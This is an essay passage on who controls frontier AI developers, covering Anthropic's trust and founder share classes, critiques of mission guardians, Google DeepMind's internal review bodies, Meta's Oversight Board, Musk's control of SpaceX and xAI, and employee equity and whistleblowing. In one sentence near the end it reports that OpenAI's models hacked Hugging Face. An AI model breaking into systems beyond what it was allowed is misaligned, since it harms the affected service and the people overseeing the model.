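| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
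| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No end date |

The founders hold a majority of the vote for every director the trust does not choose, so public investors cannot elect anyone over the founders' objection. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote. If no four agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A. Founders could keep their say over this vote even after giving away 98% of their stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

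The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the company. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, according to the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg puts the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares and a founders' stake of about 10%. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their own stake. If they all do, they will own around 2% of the company while still casting half the votes.

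This makes the founders look a little like guardians of the mission themselves. Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and nobody else can vote them out of the controlling position they hold through Founder LLC. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But the founders own stock worth many billions of dollars, and some run the company. The trustees have neither conflict, which was the reason for having a trust.

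Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a regulated industry tests a dangerous product, but neither director has had a career in AI research. A board committee normally has only the authority that its board delegates, so this committee's power depends on who controls the board. A stock exchange exemption has allowed Anthropic to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

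Once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving staggered three-year terms. Companies have often used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, since a bidder cannot replace the whole board in one year. The trust's right to elect a majority has no end date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic then. The trust's powers may therefore matter most after the founders have left, which could be too late if the most dangerous decisions come while the founders are still in charge.

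### Who could end the trust's powers

In 2023 Anthropic described the failsafe as a way for stockholders in general to overrule the trust. Earlier reports put the required majority at 85%. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

These accounts probably describe different stages of the company's rules. Before the listing, founders, staff and investors all voted without a special founders' share, so an 85% threshold required near-agreement among them. loops found no failsafe in the early October charter. That charter let stockholders convert Class T into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. The listing then introduced Classes E and F, which gave two groups inside the company a way to act against the trust.

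The new structure would have changed the effect of an 85% threshold even if the number had stayed the same. Suppose that the founders' share counts in the vote, as it does on most matters:

- Public investors could not end the trust's powers alone, because Class A never has more than 49.9% of the votes.
- The founders could not do it alone either, because they would have only 50.1% from Class F, plus the votes of their own Class A shares.
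- The founders could do it with about 70% of the Class A votes, which would supply the missing 34.9 percentage points. Their own Class A shares would count towards this.

If thezvi is right, the founders can make do with fewer investors by winning over employees. Either way, nobody can end the trust's powers without the founders. Employees' say through Class E is almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most may care more about the mission than the average stockholder, although many of them also work for the founders.

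The failsafe originally protected investors from trustees who went too far, as Morley and colleagues described it. It now seems to protect the founders at least as much, because trustees who wanted to replace the chief executive would have to consider whether his co-founders and staff would respond by taking away the trustees' powers. Investors who disliked the trust would have to persuade the founders first.

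This may change again when the founders leave. Classes E and F would disappear, leaving Class A as the only class with general voting rights. If the failsafe still existed, public investors would presumably control it, and the trust's majority would no longer face opposition from the founders. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. According to KSL, even if Class T passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the company's rules would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions.

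### Guardians who do too little or too much

Critics of arrangements like the trust usually expect them to be too weak. Tallarita and the Harvard chapter on amoral drift both argued that a company's need for money and staff would wear its guardians down. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept that this can happen but worry more that guardians may do too much, both harming investors and defeating their own mission. They call this outcome "double trouble".

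Fried and Reiter's reasoning starts with incentives. Investors can judge directors by the company's profits and replace them if they do badly. Benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal to tie bonuses to, and a guardian whom investors cannot dismiss has little to lose from misjudging what would benefit humanity. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals", meaning that they act for a public that did not choose them and cannot remove them.

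The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to keep a Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever controlled finances and operations.

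For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the dispute reached courts in both countries. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the conflict, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

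The directors did not get what they wanted either. They had tried to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, but their attempt made those sales harder to stop. In 2022, before the old licence had run out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to continue them permanently. Unilever separated its ice cream businesses into another company in 2025, which protects Unilever from any future decision by the same directors.

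Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. The directors put investors at risk of losing everything, apparently at least partly because they thought the mission required it. After Altman returned, several of the company's most safety-minded researchers left to start ventures that could compete with it. On this account, the directors weakened the safety culture they had been trying to defend.

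Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic may have avoided this because investors could dismiss its trustees. Under this failsafe, trustees who want to delay a profitable model must consider whether stockholders would tolerate the delay, and they may give way even if no one threatens them. Fried and Reiter therefore think the failsafe makes trustees less likely to do too much but more likely to do too little.

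Not every company under a foundation or trust faces this problem. A trust controls the Hershey Company and a foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and both companies have outside investors. Fried and Reiter exclude them because their controlling bodies want much the same thing as investors do. A body that funds charitable work from a company's profits has good reason to want those profits to grow. Other companies, such as Bosch and Patagonia, have a controlling body with a mission but no outside investors for it to override.

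The OpenAI Foundation has moved somewhat closer to the Hershey model since it exchanged the profit cap for ordinary shares. It is now less likely to clash with investors, but only because it shares more of their interests. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so they are freer to disagree with investors and more exposed to the conflict that Fried and Reiter describe.

### What three companies can show

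The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and only two of those lacked a failsafe. They acknowledge this and do not claim that such guardians always fail. Fried also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, so he knew that dispute well but also had a part in it.

Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for two decades before it broke down. Few corporate arrangements last that long without a serious dispute, and anyone studying this one up to 2020 would have counted it as a success. The breakdown did as much damage as it did partly because the directors of a small subsidiary had an unusual ability to embarrass a parent company many times its size. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, oversee the whole company.

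OpenAI is a doubtful example of guardians doing too much. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they no longer trust, and their shareholders often approve. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but avoided it. The researchers who left may also have had other reasons.

The guardians lost in both cases because someone else controlled what the company needed to operate. Unilever could arrange sales in Israel without the Ben & Jerry's board, and Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "fully insulated" because investors could not dismiss them, but investors and business partners could still bypass them. The evidence fits Fried and Reiter's warning about reckless guardians and the older complaint that guardians have too little power equally well. A failsafe would not obviously have helped either mission.

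Fried and Reiter also make an argument that is separate from their count of cases. If only one or two AI companies have guardians, companies without them can take the opportunities that the guardians turn down. The benefit to the public then depends on how far behind those rivals are. Fried and Reiter conclude that regulators should not rely on companies to adopt strong guardians voluntarily, and predict that few will.

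The paper appeared in May 2026, before the share held by Anthropic's founders was public, and it treats the failsafe mainly as a bargain between trustees and investors. The founders now stand between those two groups, so trustees may worry less about being dismissed by impatient investors and more about keeping the support of the people they oversee.

### The defence of the trust

Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, anticipated some of these objections in their 2023 account. They argue that commercial success and safety usually support each other, because a company that falls behind in technology cannot lead on safety. Trustees would then have little reason to fight investors over everyday matters. Trustees also face more oversight than the phrase "agents without principals" implies. They serve one-year terms, so their fellow trustees must regularly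 decide whether to keep them. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone new. The company can sue to enforce the trust's agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

These provisions make reckless trustees less likely, but nearly all of them hold the trustees accountable to the company or its stockholders. The trust is meant to help the public, yet the lawyers describe no way for members of the public to enforce its purpose, so a trustee would have less to fear from doing too little than from doing too much.

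The choice of trustees has also changed the trust's character. The first five included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By October, the only one of the five left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They know a great deal about foreign policy, financial crises and science. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the risk of losing control of AI was less well represented, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about it. thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

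This may suit trustees whose main job is to choose directors. But a trust without specialists has to rely on others to tell it when a technical problem is serious enough to justify using its powers, and it is likely to ask Anthropic's own staff, among others.

Outsiders have also found it hard to establish what the trust can do. An early forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the possibility that the unpublished trust agreement would leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody had intended this. In October 2026, loops was still asking for that agreement and for a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint. The trust has placed several directors on the board, so the worry that it had no powers at all now looks too strong. Without the documents, it is harder to dismiss doubts about how freely the trust can use those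 powers.

### Could the trust remove the chief executive?

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them, elect others and wait for the new majority to vote.

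OpenAI's directors needed only one board vote to remove Sam Altman in 2023. A slower process would give Anthropic's trustees time to prepare their case and find out how staff would react, but it would also give the founders time to organise against them. The board majority chosen by the trust can outvote the founders, but the founders hold most of the stockholders' votes, and with the employees' help they may be able to change the trust itself.

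There is no public record of the trust removing a director, or of its directors stopping a decision that Anthropic's executives wanted to make. The executives may have taken the trustees' likely objections into account, or no serious disagreement may have arisen. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects "the real test" to come when serving the public becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

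The trust has been slow to use even its undisputed powers. It left a seat on Anthropic's board empty for more than four months in the run-up to the listing, and for part of that time it had only three trustees.

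## Developers controlled by a founder or a parent company

As OpenAI and Anthropic grew, investors, state officials and a trust gained some power to object to decisions by the companies' leaders. But a developer controlled by a founder or a parent company can add billions of dollars in revenue without anyone new gaining the power to overrule its leader. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can fund the AI laboratory Google DeepMind from the profits of its other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk holds most of them at SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI.

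### Spare cash and permanent votes

The economist Michael Jensen explained in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) how a company's profits can protect its managers from outside scrutiny. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has funded every project it expects to earn more than the cost of capital. Shareholders would usually like to receive this money, but managers often prefer to keep it because a larger company brings them more power and pay. If managers pay it out, they must raise money for their next big project, and lenders and investors will then examine the plan.

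Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had large surpluses after the price rises of the 1970s and spent them on unprofitable exploration and unrelated businesses. He recommended that such companies take on debt, because creditors can take a company to court if it misses a payment, while shareholders can do little if it cuts its dividend. He expected less of this waste at fast-growing companies with good projects and no spare cash, because they have to keep going back to investors for money.

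Jensen was worried about waste rather than danger, and managers with spare cash can spend it on an unprofitable safety team as easily as on a reckless model. But his argument explains why nobody outside the company gets to ask which they chose.

Supervoting shares can keep a founder in control even when the company needs outside money. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company has 10*s* votes against 1 − *s* for everyone else. The founder therefore has a majority with any stake above 1/11, or about 9% of the company.

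Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the costs of dual-class stock rise over time. A founder may well be the best person to run a young company, but may become less suited to it as the market changes and the founder ages. The founders of Snap, a social media company, were in their twenties when it listed in 2017 and could keep control for half a century. Founders also tend to sell stock over the years, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes while keeping their votes. They have little reason to give up control, because they would lose all its private benefits and receive only a small part of any gain in the company's value. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that supervoting rights expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

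Defenders of founder control argue that it protects long-term aims from investors who want quick returns. A chief executive who delays a profitable model for more testing may lose the job if investors have enough votes to force a change. Anthropic's founders give a similar justification for their controlling share, which they hold through Founder LLC. Musk said in 2025 that he wanted more votes at Tesla, his electric car company, before building up its AI work, because he feared that activist investors would take over.

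This is a reasonable case for temporary control, which Bebchuk and Kastiel would also allow, but a weaker one for permanent control. But the most dangerous decisions about AI may come within a few years, well before any founder grows old or sells their shares. An expiry date on the founder's control would then come too late to help, and it would matter more whether anyone could correct the founder now.

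### Google DeepMind's internal reviewers

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014 and promised to set up an ethics board. The Guardian asked both companies several times who sat on the board, but DeepMind would not name the members or confirm that they had officially met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had convened. He described it as "an internal board" that discussed confidential matters.

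DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders might have kept their independence by not selling, but once Google owned DeepMind, it had little reason to grant them more unless it feared they would leave.

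DeepMind now has several review bodies, which Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describe:

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility | Reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles |
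| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder | Works on extreme risks from future systems |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and management |

Access to information is probably these bodies' greatest strength. When a model reaches a capability that could cause severe harm, DeepMind reviews a written case for its safety before releasing the model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Reviewers therefore see the evidence while they can still change the outcome. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Gemini 3 before Google decided it was safe to release.

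The reviewers are not independent, however. Every leader DeepMind names works for the company, and the most senior outsiders are directors of its parent. The Launch Review forum approves releases, so it can presumably refuse them, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the April 2026 framework leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree. The framework provides for outside experts only "as needed". There is no public record of any of these bodies stopping a model.

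Hassabis is accountable in the way any manager is, because Alphabet can replace him. Alphabet's ownership could even help safety, since Alphabet can afford to wait longer for a model than a company short of cash can. But Alphabet also sells what DeepMind makes, and Google's founders took supervoting shares before Google went public. A DeepMind researcher who thinks a release is unsafe can appeal to more senior people, but they all have a stake in the same business.

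### Meta's chief executive and its Oversight Board

Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of Meta's votes with less than a fifth of its stock, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. This makes Meta a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt it from needing a majority of independent directors. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) point out in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* that Meta has kept an independent majority anyway.

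Independent directors may get good information and ask hard questions. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove any of them, so they pass the test of independence only until they seriously disagree with him. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has used his votes to defeat the proposal each time. He was 28 when the company listed in 2012, so he is a good example of the long tenure that Bebchuk and Kastiel described.

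Meta has also given up some power to an outside body, the Oversight Board, which it created in 2019 after several crises to review its decisions about what people may post. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. In one case, the board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned about scams. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations, which Meta can decline. Two board members, Yoshino and Lemos, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. That is the board's own count, and a partly adopted recommendation may have changed very little.

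The board does better on the four tests than most bodies that oversee AI developers. It now recruits its own members, although Meta chose many of the first ones and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member. The board can overrule Meta, has done so many times and publishes its reasons. Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has a comparable public record.

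None of this applies to Meta's development of AI. The board's binding authority covers posts on Meta's platforms, so it cannot stop the company from training or releasing a model. The board also usually acts after the event. Meta can restore a post that the board thinks should have stayed up, but it cannot recall a model's files once people have downloaded them. Even on content, Meta keeps control of general policy. When the company cut back its moderation in the name of free speech, the founding member who wrote for Just Security objected publicly, but the board could only recommend a different course. Another member, Nossel, acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the board's powers are "sharply limited".

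Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies like the Oversight Board, with funding that the company cannot withdraw and members whom it can remove only for cause. The Oversight Board is good evidence that a founder with full control will sometimes accept binding rulings, but weaker evidence that a founder would accept them about a new model, because a single post rarely affects a company's revenue and delaying a model might cost billions.

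### xAI's route into SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form close to the public benefit corporation that Anthropic chose. According to The Decoder, it had to have an outsider assess its effect on society each year and publish a report. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's mission. Giving up the status ended xAI's reporting duty, though it had never given anyone outside the company the power to stop a decision.

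xAI bought X, Musk's social media platform, in March 2025, and SpaceX, a much larger company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, treats both as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He owns 48.4% of the company and has more than 82% of the votes, according to Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX*. Only holders of the supervoting Class B shares can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Fortune (2026) reported in May that overseers of several investment funds had objected in a letter that he could lose his job only by voting against himself.

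Musk could keep this position with a much smaller stake. Class B holders elect just over half the directors by themselves, however few Class B shares remain, and Musk has around 94% of those shares. If the other Class B holders kept theirs, he could reduce his stake to about 3% of SpaceX and still choose most of the board. That is well below the roughly 9% usually needed to keep control through ten-vote shares.

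Shareholders who cannot vote a leader out can normally sue, but SpaceX has limited that too. It is incorporated in Texas, which lets a company require shareholders to hold 3% of its stock before they sue directors on its behalf. At the offering price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. Shareholders need a stake of the same size to put most proposals to a vote, and they give up class actions and jury trials. "They're essentially closing off every possible avenue," the law professor Ann Lipton said in Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

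The listing did improve the information available to outsiders. SpaceX must have an audit committee of independent directors, and its prospectus gave the public audited figures for the AI business. That business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, while satellite internet brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue. Investors can use these figures to judge whether xAI is wasting money, but not whether it tests its models properly. SpaceX fails the other three tests because it has no body that is both independent of Musk and able to stop him, and so none that has ever done so.

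SpaceX is not a simple case of free cash flow, because it made a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 and needed to raise money from the public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX expected about $74 billion from the offering after costs, but that more than three-quarters of the proceeds were already committed, partly to repay debts linked to X and xAI. Spending on infrastructure and research then rose to $18 billion, from less than $3 billion a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in August that when investors worried about this spending, Musk replied that it would bring in a trillion dollars of revenue in 2030 instead of 2031. Investors could therefore question Musk and get an explanation, as Bovens's definition requires, but they could impose consequences only by selling their shares.

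A large customer might have more influence. Anthropic has a contract to buy $1.25 billion of computing a month from SpaceX, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Anthropic can presumably bargain hard over price and supply, but it has much less reason to use that influence to change how a competitor tests its models.

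### Revenue or concentrated control?

In all three cases, control was concentrated before the developer's AI business grew, so they do not show that revenue from AI weakens accountability. Zuckerberg had voting control of Meta long before it became a major AI developer, and DeepMind gave up its independence when it was a small laboratory. xAI dropped its benefit status about six months after it began releasing its chatbot, Grok.

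Profits from other businesses gave outsiders fewer occasions to object. OpenAI had to ask investors for money and state officials to approve its restructuring, and the officials used that power to keep the nonprofit in charge. DeepMind has needed neither outside money nor such approval. Doing without outside investors also has advantages, because those who funded OpenAI in 2024 pressed it to remove its limits on profit, and no outside investor could demand that of DeepMind.

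Buyers who want a company's shares badly enough will accept them with almost no power attached, as the SpaceX listing showed. Anthropic's listing, with the founders' controlling share in place, also suggests this. The need for capital may therefore not restore accountability, although Jensen thought that companies would face scrutiny whenever they returned to the market.

Tesla is a useful comparison with SpaceX because both have the same chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla went public in 2010 with one vote per share. According to Mint, Musk said in 2025 that he wanted enough control to steer the company, but that it should still be possible to remove him "if I go crazy". Tesla's revenue grew enormously after the listing, yet shareholders kept challenging him, and one who owned just nine shares persuaded a court to cancel his 2018 pay package. This suggests that voting rules and the right to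 sue matter more to accountability than revenue does, though the comparison covers only two companies, and Tesla mainly makes cars.

Growth may still have helped Musk indirectly. Tesla moved its legal base to Texas and restricted lawsuits to large shareholders. In November 2025, shareholders approved a new pay package that could be worth more than $1 trillion and would give him more of the votes. They could have rejected it, but by then much of the company's value depended on keeping him. The next month, a court restored his 2018 pay package on appeal.

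## Employees as a check when they own shares and AI does more of the work

A founder who holds most of the votes can outvote shareholders and remove directors, but researchers can still quit. Employees may therefore be the only people inside such a company who can impose consequences on its leader for a decision. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how strong this power can be, although they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than to restrain him.

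As AI developers grow, their employees may become less willing and less able to hold leaders to account. Employees of the largest developers own very valuable shares, so they may lose money if their company slows down. As AI does more of their work, leaders may also have less reason to fear losing them.

### What researchers see first

Researchers usually learn of a problem before the people who oversee the company do. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A researcher can often get a weak test changed easily while the team is still designing it, but a director who hears about it a week before launch has to either delay the release or go ahead knowing the test was weak.

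Few people have trained a leading AI model, and competitors are eager to hire those who have. Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who left OpenAI in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He joined Anthropic that month, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do. Losing an expert to a rival hurts a company, but OpenAI also lost someone who would probably have objected to later decisions. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will object less.

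Staff can also stay and refuse particular work, which is riskier for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's "andon cord", which any production-line worker can pull to stop the whole factory without being punished. They want similar protection for people who challenge decisions about AI, and they want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. Such a person is hard to find in a company that pays its staff partly in shares.

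### Pay in shares

The Harvard chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* counts researchers who own shares among its "superstakeholders", because they are hard to replace and gain if a risky strategy succeeds. In most industries, staff who own shares still worry about low wages and layoffs, so their interests differ from those of other shareholders. The chapter argues that AI researchers have little reason to worry about either, because so many companies want to hire them.

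The sums involved in employee share sales have grown quickly. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion and totaled several hundred million dollars. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion.

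By the end of September 2026, Anthropic's employees held options worth about $119 billion, according to elDiarioAR's *Los “millonarios de papel” de la IA*. More than 60% had vested, meaning the holders had worked long enough to keep them. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 people had at least $1 million in vested stock. This group is roughly half the workforce and includes junior and administrative staff.

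Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their shares on the first day of trading in November. They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, and the rest in stages over 180 days. Much of their wealth will therefore depend on the share price for months after the listing. A researcher who publicly warns about a new model during that time could cost colleagues a lot of money.

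But the listing may also make staff more independent. elDiarioAR cites the researchers Yifat Aran and Raviv Murciano-Goroff, who describe start-up shares as "golden handcuffs" because employees who cannot sell them are reluctant to leave. People who have sold enough to live on can afford to resign or risk displeasing their managers. The superstakeholder argument applies most clearly to staff who are rich only on paper, as OpenAI's were in 2023, and less clearly to people who already have several million dollars in the bank.

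The Harvard chapter suggests linking pay to safety. Employees would receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. The chapter notes that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over pay, and that some harms may appear long after the three years. It favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. The scheme could also discourage the reporting of accidents, because employees who reported one would reduce their own pay and their colleagues'.

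Anthropic's founders and some other employees have pledged stock to charity, which weakens the link between the share price and their own wealth. But a donor who hopes to pay for medicines or safety research still has a reason to want a high share price. Management can also keep the votes attached to donated shares. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has irrevocable rights to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold gifts until they go to charities. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the listing price.

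### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

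Under these terms, former employees had more money to lose by criticizing OpenAI as its valuation rose, even though the contract stayed the same. When the valuation went from $29 billion to $80 billion, the most a former employee could lose nearly tripled. Researchers who had joined early and knew the company best usually had the most at risk.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It also released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

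Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his wealth, which is good evidence against the strongest form of the superstakeholder argument. But the agreements remained secret until a few people spoke out, which suggests that shares kept many others quiet. OpenAI changed its policy after press coverage and public anger, and there is no sign that its board had found the problem first.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to drop agreements that barred criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation. All four signatories who still worked at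 OpenAI withheld their names.

### Channels for reporting concerns

OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised staff a way to report suspected breaches anonymously to the official responsible for the framework. It also promised to protect them from retaliation, and ruled out any agreement that would stop them from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing that such an agreement existed.

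Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was the official who received its reports in 2024. He was well placed to understand a technical complaint and act on it, but he was also a senior leader with a large stake in the company. The framework therefore provided a separate route to the board for complaints about his own conduct. Channels of this kind are better suited to reporting a skipped test than to raising a disagreement about strategy. An employee who thought the founders as a group were moving too fast would have had to decide whether that broke any rule.

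These documents set out procedures but give no figures for how often people have used those procedures. Even with such figures, it would be hard to tell whether a company of several thousand people that received no reports in a year had few problems or had staff who did not trust the hotline. Whistleblower laws now protect some disclosures, but they matter most to people who already have evidence that their company broke a rule.

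### Objections from inside in 2026

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could advance too quickly for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

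Many of the signatories presumably own shares that would lose value if AI progress slowed. But the statement does not ask any company to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi stresses that it calls for preparation rather than an immediate change of speed. Employees lose less from a slowdown that also binds their employer's competitors than from one that affects only their employer.

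The statement also posed little challenge to management. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. This support made the statement much safer to sign than the 2024 letter, which probably explains some of the difference in the number of signatories. The statement is therefore better evidence of what employees and executives agree on than of what employees would do if they disagreed with executives.

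Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at both companies, went further when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of racing towards AI that improves itself. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He left without any shares because he had been at Anthropic for four months and its shares begin to vest after six.

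Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what people would do as the pressure grew. His resignation shows that at least one researcher put his beliefs ahead of a large payment, though he had less to lose than colleagues who had spent years building up shares. Outsiders can learn little from it about whether Anthropic was following its own rules.

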